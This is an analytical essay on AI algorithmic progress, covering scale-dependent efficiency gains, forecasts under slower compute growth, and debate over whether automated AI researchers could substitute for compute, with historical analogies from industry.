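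A simpler comparison supports efficiency gains of a few times a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates from this difference that efficiency rose two to five times a year. At ten times a year, DeepSeek's V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, though the two models have much in common.

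### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All these estimates cover a period when compute was growing quickly. The 2024 estimate implied that pretraining had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

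They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its normalisation or its optimizer, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older kind of language model it replaced, evidently because some improvements solved the same problem. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) brought the total gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a 290-fold gap.

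They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and most of the gap closed. Each design's loss followed the curve floor + a × C^(−b), where C is compute and b was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow about 10^(0.093/0.067), or 24, times to keep up, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Switching from OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data to DeepMind's 2022 rule contributes a further factor of 3.7, which also grows with compute. All the other innovations together contribute a factor of 2.6. The total efficiency gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the two changes that depend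 on compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations would give only about a 20-fold gain over the decade, or roughly 1.3 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper's results as gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. By either set of figures, developers with large budgets gained much more from the same published ideas.

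The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolated curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain by 2023 would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold. Over 11 years, though, that range corresponds to gains of only 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can scale, because researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers.

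Suppose a developer invents nothing new and trains the same kind of transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute. Its algorithms would appear to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but would show no improvement over the previous year's transformer. If the developer's compute stopped growing, the apparent 63% annual gain would stop immediately, even with its researchers working as hard as before. A forecast that extends the historical rate into a period of flat compute would count gains that no longer occur.

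Gundlach and colleagues may have understated this effect. They treated the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites later work that estimates the factor at 7 to 20 and finds that it increases with compute.

Better data might be an exception, because a developer can improve its data without building larger models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using combinations of publicly known model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with only 3.7 times for the newer designs.

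The gains from data may shrink as models grow. Removing poor text helps a small model a great deal because it has little capacity, but a large model can learn from almost any text, and strict filtering leaves it too little to train on. Most of the datasets were also drawn from the same collection of web pages, which developers can sort better but can't enlarge. Measured together, the newest design and data improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, close to the small-scale rate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's experiments.

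### Did researchers need large runs to find the gains?

Large runs may have been necessary for discovering better methods as well as for benefiting from them. In Forethought's account, a new method has to outperform an established one that researchers have tuned for years, and a clumsy first version may fail to do so in a small run. If the method's advantage grows with compute, even a clumsy version will outperform the established one in a large run, so researchers need less skill to notice the advantage.

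The transformer is a poor example of this. It was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, far less than a billionth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Researchers with very small budgets could have seen the difference, although the people who built the first transformer didn't have today's settings.

The 2022 rule for balancing model size and data improved on the earlier one. By Forethought's account, the two rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP and differ only in larger runs, so a laboratory limited to smaller runs would have had no practical reason to switch. But later researchers traced the earlier rule's error partly to how OpenAI's team had counted parameters and set up the start of training, and a more careful study of small runs might have caught both problems.

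Reinforcement learning on long reasoning is the best example of an algorithmic advance that depended on more capable models. Researchers could have thought of it in 2019, but their experiments would probably have failed because GPT-2 would have solved too few problems to earn rewards.

Historical data can't show how much discovery depended on compute, because compute budgets grew while methods improved. The transformer was the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so if it didn't need large runs, researchers could probably keep finding important methods after compute stopped growing, though they would gradually use up the ideas that work at the scales available to them. Forethought adds that today's large runs may offer more undiscovered ideas than the small runs of the past did, in which case past progress at small scale would lead us to underestimate future progress.

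### Three years with slower compute growth

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year regardless of hardware. A developer's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year if its training compute quadruples, 6-fold if its training compute doubles, and 3-fold if its training compute stays flat. In the last column of the table, efficiency growth instead depends on compute growth. Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year when compute is flat and faster when compute grows, reaching 3-fold when compute quadruples.

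| Yearly growth in training compute | Training compute after three years | Effective compute, if efficiency always triples | Effective compute, if efficiency also depends on compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 64× | 1,728× | 1,728× |
| 2× | 8× | 216× | 76× |
| None | 1× | 27× | 3.4× |

Even in the more favourable column, the developer with flat compute ends up with less than a sixtieth of the effective compute it would have had with fast-growing compute. It would need nearly seven years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in three. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year, it would need about 18 years to reach that same level.

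Efficiency would have to grow 12-fold a year, instead of threefold, to make up fully for flat compute. If compute growth slowed only from fourfold to twofold a year, efficiency would have to grow sixfold. Some of the estimates above are that high, but they describe years in which compute was growing. If efficiency was rising tenfold a year then, effective compute was rising fortyfold, and developers would have more to make up if compute slowed.

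### Forecasts of longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used this argument to forecast time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and developers find better algorithms only by using experimental compute, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecast isn't evidence against one.

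The model gives a simple result:

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research and training compute

The constant c combines two effects. With the paper's parameter values, a tenfold increase in training compute directly lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. The matching increase in experiments eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient, which lengthens the horizon another 2.7-fold, or nearly eightfold in total. If compute grows half as fast (in logarithmic terms), so does the horizon. When the researchers added human staff to the model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth still slowed the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

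To check the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open model families from Meta and Alibaba. As the model predicts, horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of data.

One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require has to be made after the slowdown begins.

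If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays get longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

The forecast's dates are already outdated because horizons have grown faster than it assumed. It extended a trend of doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Faster growth before 2028 would shorten the delays by letting developers pass more milestones before the slowdown, but it would not change the model's central claim that slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability.

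### GPT-5 and the move to later training stages

GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, although its final training run was probably smaller. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's models improved through post-training, especially through more reinforcement learning.

This period is the closest thing to a test of what happens when the largest training runs stop growing, and capabilities kept rising quickly during it. Ho thinks improved data explains this progress better than scale-dependent methods do. In reinforcement learning, much of that data consists of practice tasks with automatic scoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have been spending billions of dollars on data.

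However, OpenAI's research budget was still growing quickly, so it wasn't short of compute overall. GPT-5 therefore shows that a developer can improve its models for a year or two without a larger final training run, but not what would happen if compute for experiments were flat too.

Reinforcement learning could also grow quickly because it started small. If a training run uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 units to 109, an increase of only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it to 199, and the one after that to 1,099. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

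Longer reasoning moves some of the computation from training to use. Early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models would have done with about ten times the pretraining compute. But they generate far more tokens per answer, so a developer that reduces training compute this way may need many more chips to serve its customers.

### Does efficiency reduce the demand for compute?

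If a method halves the compute needed for each answer and customers ask for as many answers as before, the developer needs half as many chips. But a lower price usually attracts more use, which economists call a rebound. If use more than doubles, total demand for compute rises.

Suppose better algorithms triple efficiency and the price falls by two-thirds. If a 1% cut in price raises use by about 0.5%, use grows 1.7-fold and the developer needs 42% less compute. If a 1% cut raises use by about 1.5%, use grows 5.2-fold and the developer needs 73% more compute.

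The AI market of 2026 looks more like the second case. Epoch AI estimated in September that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion over roughly the same period. If OpenAI's prices fell 13-fold, its customers must have bought about 40 times as much AI, measured at constant quality. If they had bought only as much as before, its revenue would have dropped to $1 billion.

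Lower prices don't explain all of that growth, since OpenAI also released better models that could do new kinds of work. Many customers switched to those models and never got a 13-fold price cut. But OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, which it is unlikely to have done if efficiency had been reducing its needs. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, also shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

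In training, how better algorithms affect demand for chips depends on the developer's goal. A company that wants to match last year's best model can do it with fewer chips each year, but one that wants the best model will use the chips it saves to train a stronger one. It also has reason to buy more chips, since better algorithms make each additional chip more useful.

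## Could abundant AI researchers make up for a fixed stock of compute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed in their forecast that extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing unless experimental compute grows too. A company that automated its whole research staff would then gain little until more chips arrived, but if the assumption is wrong, a software intelligence explosion could start on the chips already installed. Whether it holds depends largely on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute, which nobody has measured well.

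### Why more researchers might not help

Researchers have to test most new ideas in training runs, which take chips. A million AI researchers could speed up progress by planning experiments more carefully than today's staff. But once every chip is running a well-chosen experiment, further planning adds very little. Progress would then slow, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Each later improvement takes more experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many a month.

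Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* applies an estimate from manufacturing to this argument. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that σ, which measures how readily capital and labour replace each other, is about 0.7 in American factories. Epoch AI concludes that a software-driven acceleration would fade at this value before efficiency had improved tenfold.

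In the CES formula with equal weights on compute and labour, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 limits progress to about five times its present pace, however many researchers there are. The final version of Oberfield and Raval's study (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for σ, which puts the limit between about two and five times the present pace.

Epoch AI doesn't show how it got from a limit on speed to a limit on how long the acceleration could last, but a simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so algorithms that are 1% more efficient provide 1% more researchers. Let s be the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more researchers, and let r, the returns to research effort, be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A 1% gain in efficiency raises effort by s%, which eventually produces a further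 gain of r × s%. Progress accelerates only while r × s is above 1. If σ is below 1, s falls as researchers become more plentiful relative to chips, so r has to be higher for progress to keep accelerating. The table assumes that 1% more researchers and 1% more chips are equally useful at the start.

| Researchers, relative to the start | r needed if σ = 0.7 | r needed if σ = 0.83 | r needed if σ = 1 |
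|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10× | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 100× | 8.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000× | 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If r were 2.5 and σ 0.7, progress would stop accelerating once efficiency had risen 2.6-fold, which fits Epoch AI's claim. If r were 5 with the same σ, the acceleration would last until efficiency had risen about 25-fold, or 1,000-fold with a σ of 0.83. The claim therefore depends as much on r, which is also uncertain, as on σ. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r come from years when compute was growing quickly, so larger training runs may have made possible some of the gains attributed to researchers.

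Epoch AI also reports that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether researchers could replace them. Epoch AI adds that programmers have automated parts of research for decades without causing an explosion in scientific progress. This is weaker evidence, since those tools left most of a researcher's work to people. Epoch AI itself calls the quality of the evidence low and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research.

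### Are factories a good guide?

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks economists' estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, are not a reliable guide to AI research. One of his many reasons is that σ is hard to estimate even in factories, because wages, technology and investment all change together. Another is that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour a thousandfold or more.

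He is right that such small changes can't show which value of σ would hold at a thousand times the labour. This weakens the evidence but doesn't favour either side, because the true curve could level off sooner than the CES formula predicts outside the observed range.

Davidson also argues that substitution gets easier with time, citing Charles Jones. Jones sought to explain how American income per person could grow at a steady average rate for about 125 years while computers and other equipment became much cheaper relative to other goods. In standard growth theory, this is possible only if production is Cobb-Douglas, meaning that σ is 1, but most studies find a σ below 1. Capital's share of income would also be constant in a Cobb-Douglas industry, but between 1960 and 1996 it rose from about 25% to over 40% in American agriculture and fell from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles.

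Jones resolves the puzzle by treating each production technique as rigid and suited to one mix of inputs, while inventors keep discovering new techniques. In one simulation, he drew 300 techniques at random from a Pareto distribution and compared the best with the one that used the least capital. Between the two, 1% more capital per worker gave about 0.34% more output, very close to the 0.33% that a Cobb-Douglas function would predict.

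### Could laboratories reorganise in days?

Davidson suggests that a shortage of compute would at first limit millions of AI researchers, but that they might reorganise within days or weeks to do research that relies on much more thought and much less compute.

In Jones's model, a large change in the mix of inputs requires very many discoveries. With the simulation's numbers, two-thirds of recipes are usable at a capital-to-labour ratio of 1, but only about one in 1.5 million at a ratio of 0.001. An industry that had found only 300 recipes would almost certainly have none that could employ everyone at the lower ratio. Fast-thinking researchers could invent more recipes, but they would also have to find out which ones work.

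How long research takes to adapt to a fixed stock of compute depends on the change. AI researchers could rewrite experimental code, divide the work differently and analyse old results within days. But if they invented a way to predict a large model's performance from tiny runs, they would have to check it against large runs, which can take months. Laboratories have one advantage over factories, since an AI chip can run a different kind of experiment the next day.

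Jones's later work is less encouraging for Davidson. Jones and Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and only 19% higher by 2060. This is mainly because tasks are complements, so the slow work that people still do holds back the rest. The percentages describe a whole economy and don't carry over to an AI company, but slow experiments could similarly hold back a company that had automated all of its thinking.

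Davidson also mentions an extreme case where unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's calculations in their heads and so need no experimental compute. He uses it only to show that the ceiling can't hold if the number of researchers is unlimited, and concedes that it isn't feasible. AI researchers also run on chips. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 74 billion operations to write one token, so even if it did a multiplication with every token, an ordinary program could do the same work with billions of times less compute.

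A less extreme version of this problem affects every plan to automate research. If the stock of chips is fixed, a chip that is running AI researchers can't also run their experiments. Tadepalli models research tasks as complements but leaves the question of how to divide compute between these two uses to future research.

### Smarter and faster researchers

Factory data show what happens when firms hire more workers, but not what would happen if the workers became much cleverer or thought ten times as fast. Davidson cites a survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times, which is above the ceiling of about five implied by a σ of 0.7. At a σ of 0.83, a laboratory would need about 100 times as many ordinary researchers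 to match that speed.

Eight guesses are weak evidence, but there's good reason to expect ability to matter, because better researchers waste fewer experiments, which has the same effect as giving them more chips. If one idea in ten works, a researcher with perfect judgement would need one test per success instead of ten, so avoiding failed ideas could make the same compute at most ten times as productive. Any further gain would have to come from ideas that each bring a larger improvement, and nobody knows how much superhuman ability would help researchers find them.

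Faster thinking helps mainly when experiments are short. If an experiment takes a day and people spend a week studying the result and planning the next one, instant thinking would cut the cycle from eight days to one. If the experiment takes a month, instant thinking would cut the cycle only from 37 days to 30.

### More experiments from the same chips

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* notes that past improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Davidson therefore argues that sceptics are wrong to treat experiments as a fixed input just because the supply of chips is fixed.

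If this is right, σ hardly matters. A tenfold gain in efficiency would provide ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments, so research effort would rise tenfold whether the two were substitutes or complements. Progress would then accelerate as long as r was above 1, a lower threshold than the 2 or more in the table.

Sceptics can reply that researchers need near-frontier experiments, and that better algorithms don't increase the number they can run. A laboratory could keep testing models of today's capability, which would take less compute every year, but the results would have to remain informative about much more capable models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that a key point in the debate is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

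Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments haven't been essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The leading companies took a growing share of the world's compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments each could run may not have fallen. They also hired many more researchers, which could have hidden some of the effect. Some methods also bring larger gains in larger training runs, so as runs grew, measured progress could have stayed high even if researchers were making fewer discoveries.

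### How low is the ceiling?

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87. In the CES formula with equal weights, that range implies a ceiling of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. He considers what trillions of superhuman researchers could do, and finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He concludes that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

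A rough calculation, using invented and optimistic numbers, shows how large the gains could be. Suppose that stopping poor experiments early cuts the compute needed for each comparison by a factor of 3.2, choosing ideas better cuts the number of tests by a factor of 1.8, and better code lets the chips do 1.5 times as much work. Together, these changes would let the same chips support nearly nine times as much progress. A design that tests seven changes at once could contribute another factor of four, bringing the total to about 35. Some of these methods overlap or interfere with each other, and laboratories already use them to some extent, so a ceiling of 30 is believable, but so is 10.

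Davidson's values for σ don't provide independent support for fast progress, because he chose them partly to match the speeds he finds plausible. His estimate of the maximum speed is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept that the maximum speed is low.

In another reply, Davidson questions whether the same scarce input has to limit all research. The CES formula with σ below 1 describes a process in which one scarce input holds back everything. But AI developers may have several separate routes to better models, such as small experiments, software that helps an existing model use tools, or models that generate training data for their successors. Only one of these would have to avoid the compute shortage. Chan and colleagues add that some algorithmic progress may need no experiments.

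These routes could produce an explosion only if their gains were large enough. AlphaEvolve found faster code without training new models, but it cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Generating training data takes a lot of inference compute, and developers still have to train a model to find out whether the data helped. Software around a model can make it more useful without any training, but the model's abilities still limit what the software can achieve. A laboratory could therefore gain a lot from each route and still need large experiments to keep making progress.

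### Does the formula fit AI's own history?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the CES formula with a low σ fails when the inputs change by many orders of magnitude. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, while frontier research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ is 0.7 and both inputs are equally useful today, the formula implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%.

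The formula also predicts that AI companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper and more plentiful, but that share has grown. Greenblatt's objection is strong evidence against a low σ between researchers and raw compute.

It works less well if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude. In that case, companies have to spend more on compute every year just to run the same number of experiments, as we would expect if σ is low.

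Greenblatt imagines a company with OpenAI's compute but with researchers who think at a tenth of the speed, the best of whom are only as good as OpenAI's median employee. He guesses that it would progress about a tenth as fast as OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better and faster researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

Hiring explains part of that coincidence. A company short of researchers will hire more until compute limits it just as much, so we should expect to find companies near the point where both matter. But nobody can hire people who think ten times as fast, so companies can't have adjusted their compute to suit them. The thought experiment therefore gives some reason to expect gains from speed and ability, though the size of those gains is again a guess.

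### What is lost when agents multiply

Even with plenty of compute, a large workforce of AI researchers might achieve less than its size suggests. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, predicts that AI systems will become central to AI development without causing runaway progress. He expects more loss and repetition as companies add agents and compute to a problem.

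One reason is that copies of the same model have similar ideas. Suppose a model could suggest 100 different improvements, all equally likely, and each agent proposes one at random. One hundred agents would propose about 63 different improvements, and 300 agents about 95. Another 10,000 agents would add only about five more.

Lambert also uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90% of a job can be divided among workers and the other 10% has to be done in sequence, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, and 100 workers about nine times as fast. Adding more workers can never make it more than ten times as fast. Lambert thinks the sequential part of AI research is the judgement of a few excellent researchers and the time experiments take. A researcher can usually direct three or four agents with great benefit, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

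Some of these losses could shrink as the models improve. More capable agents could supervise other agents, and developers could train models with different strengths or assign them different approaches. Lambert predicts that the problem will affect the models too. The time experiments take is harder to reduce, since it doesn't depend on who supervises the work.

Lambert also argues that agents do well when they can improve a single score, such as a model's loss, whereas the best researchers combine many changes that must work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at something else. Automated searches for better model designs never changed his job, although many people expected them to transform the field during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022. Today's agents can do much more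 than those searches, and Lambert expects them to take over a good deal of routine research, but he doubts they will discover new approaches as important as reasoning models.

Lambert also thinks people will still decide which projects get expensive compute. AI systems can easily test small changes, but a company is unlikely to let them spend billions of dollars on experiments without human approval. He considers this a small source of delay compared with the others.

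### What four laboratories' records show

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly in AI companies. In their model, its value largely determines whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion could happen whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, and an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. If improvements did work that way, a fixed human staff could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

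They assume that a company does a given amount of research as cheaply as possible, so its compute per employee reveals σ as relative prices change:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, so permanent differences between companies don't affect the result.

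Most of the data involve guesswork. The employee counts include operations and product staff. The wage figures come from DeepMind's financial statements and, for some years, OpenAI's. The rest come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu took the price of compute to be the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

This regression gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose. If the inputs were complements, that share should have fallen.

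Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which adds a term for training compute (T) to the equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The table includes the checks, with standard errors in brackets.

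| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

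The raw-compute estimate of σ falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate prices differently, although they describe the results as similar across all the checks. Because σ is then below 1, the inputs become weak complements and the formula again has a ceiling, at about 325 times today's pace with equal weights. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to show whether σ is above or below 1.

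The raw-compute estimate has a more basic problem. Companies may have bought more compute because they discovered that larger models worked better, and would have done so even if prices hadn't fallen. In the regression, that would make it look as if compute easily replaces researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation in their data.

### Why the low estimate is partly built in

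Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. Because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on that ratio, their data contain no variation in the input whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

The assumption that K is always a third of T also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. If Whitfill and Wu overestimate a company's training compute in some year, both sides go up together. Such errors push the coefficient on T towards 1, which in the model implies a σ of zero. Because T already accounts for K, the price term can only explain changes in the number of employees. Employment at these companies grew while wages rose relative to the price of compute, which tends to make the estimated σ low or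 even negative.

This makes it hard to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. But even then, errors in the training compute figures could have changed it.

Later spending data don't support a fixed ratio of a third. OpenAI's ratio was about nine and, counted the same way, Z.ai's was 7 and MiniMax's was 3.4. Much of the compute that OpenAI had classified as training was probably experimental. The regression's constant for each company would correct for a steady error, but not for a change like the 80% rise in OpenAI's ratio in 2025.

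If, for example, the true ratio rose by 80% whenever wages tripled relative to the price of compute, with training runs of the same size, the regression would underestimate σ by about 0.5. The true value would then be about 0.4 instead of −0.1, so researchers and experiments would still be complements, but extra researchers would no longer be useless. If the ratio had instead fallen during the sample, the regression would overestimate σ. The near-frontier estimate is therefore very weak evidence that compute would stop an intelligence explosion, and the raw-compute estimate is no stronger as evidence that it wouldn't.

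### How to measure substitution properly

The easiest improvement would be for AI companies to publish their research compute and research staff for each year, separately from final training runs and product teams. That would remove the need for the assumed ratio, but companies would still choose both inputs for reasons that the data don't show. A survey of research managers, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest, could avoid this problem. But managers know little about conditions far from their own, so their answers about having a thousand times as many researchers would be guesses.

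In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ.

In such a trial, a company could give many small research teams the same task, such as making a language model cheaper to train. It would randomly assign each team a number of AI agents and an amount of compute for experiments. Some teams would get ten or 1,000 times as many agents with the same compute, while others would get more compute with the same number of agents. The company would then test each team's best method on a model much larger than any the team had trained, so that a method that works only on small models wouldn't count as progress.

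The experiment needs large differences in the number of researchers. Suppose teams with identical resources typically differ in output by about 50%. To tell a σ of 0.83 from a σ of 1 by doubling the number of researchers, the company would need about 27,000 teams in each group. With 1,000 times as many researchers, output would rise 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1, so fewer than ten teams in each group should be enough. A company couldn't hire 1,000 people for every researcher it has, but it could run that many AI agents for a few weeks.

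The company could also test Davidson's other replies. It could give some teams a more capable or faster model, to see whether ability or speed makes up for a shortage of compute better than adding agents does. It could also repeat the trial with the same teams for several months, to see whether they learn to work with less compute per agent, as Jones's theory would predict.

The results would apply most directly to small models. A company that wanted results for near-frontier experiments would have to give some teams a sizeable fraction of the compute used in its largest training run, which would cost tens of millions of dollars per team at OpenAI's scale. It could probably afford only a few such trials, and would have to see whether σ changed as the experiments got larger.

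## How did past industries get around a missing input?

Until companies run trials like these, nobody can say how well AI researchers would cope with a fixed stock of chips. Other industries have lost an important input, or needed more of it than they could get, and their history shows what people tried and how long it took.

### Why shortages attract inventors

Inventors often gave a shortage of one particular input as their motive, as Rosenberg (1969) pointed out in *The Direction of Technological Change*. Economists used to assume that inventors look for ways to save an input when it becomes expensive, but by the 1960s many doubted this. A firm wants to lower its total costs, so even when wages rise, an invention that saves £100 on machinery is worth as much as one that saves £100 on labour. Rosenberg's explanation was that firms always want to cut costs, so engineers need something more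 specific to show them where to start, such as a machine that stands idle because another can't keep up with it.

One of his examples is high-speed steel. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, the American engineer Frederick Taylor and his colleagues showed cutting tools made of this new alloy. The tools made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of about 22. Existing lathes couldn't run that fast or withstand the strain, so over the next decade manufacturers redesigned their frames, gears and controls. Some of the changes went well beyond what the new steel required, such as letting operators change a lathe's speed by shifting a lever.

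The risk of losing an input can shape what people invent even when its price hasn't changed. When boilermakers in Manchester went on strike in the 1830s, their employer, William Fairbairn, developed a riveting machine. By his account, two men and a boy could use it to fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy did by hand in a twelve-hour day. A Chinese developer that can't count on buying Nvidia chips next year has a similar reason to adapt its software to Huawei's.

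Rosenberg thought imbalances worked best as a stimulus when the people who noticed a problem also had the skills to solve it. Farmers had problems as urgent as those in machine shops, but many of these had to wait for agricultural colleges and trained specialists. AI laboratories are more like the machine shops, since the engineers who run short of compute are often the ones who design the experiments. Rosenberg cautioned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and that new constraints had only sometimes been beneficial.

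Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, described a similar process in large systems. As a system grows, engineers concentrate on the part that lags, because improving the other parts gains them little. Hughes called the lagging part a "reverse salient," a term from military history for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) examines his account as one of four influential models of such systems.

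Copper wiring was the lagging part of Thomas Edison's lighting network in the early 1880s. Doubling the voltage lets a wire with a quarter of the cross-section carry the same power with the same percentage loss, but Edison's lamps needed about 110 volts. He arranged them in two 110-volt circuits that shared a middle wire, so the outer wires worked at 220 volts and the network needed over 60% less copper. He still couldn't economically supply customers more than about a mile from the generator. Alternating current solved that problem because transformers could raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer, but it required different generators and much other new equipment. Hughes concluded that when engineers can't fix the lagging part within a system, a rival system may replace it.

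### Necessary goods and necessary uses

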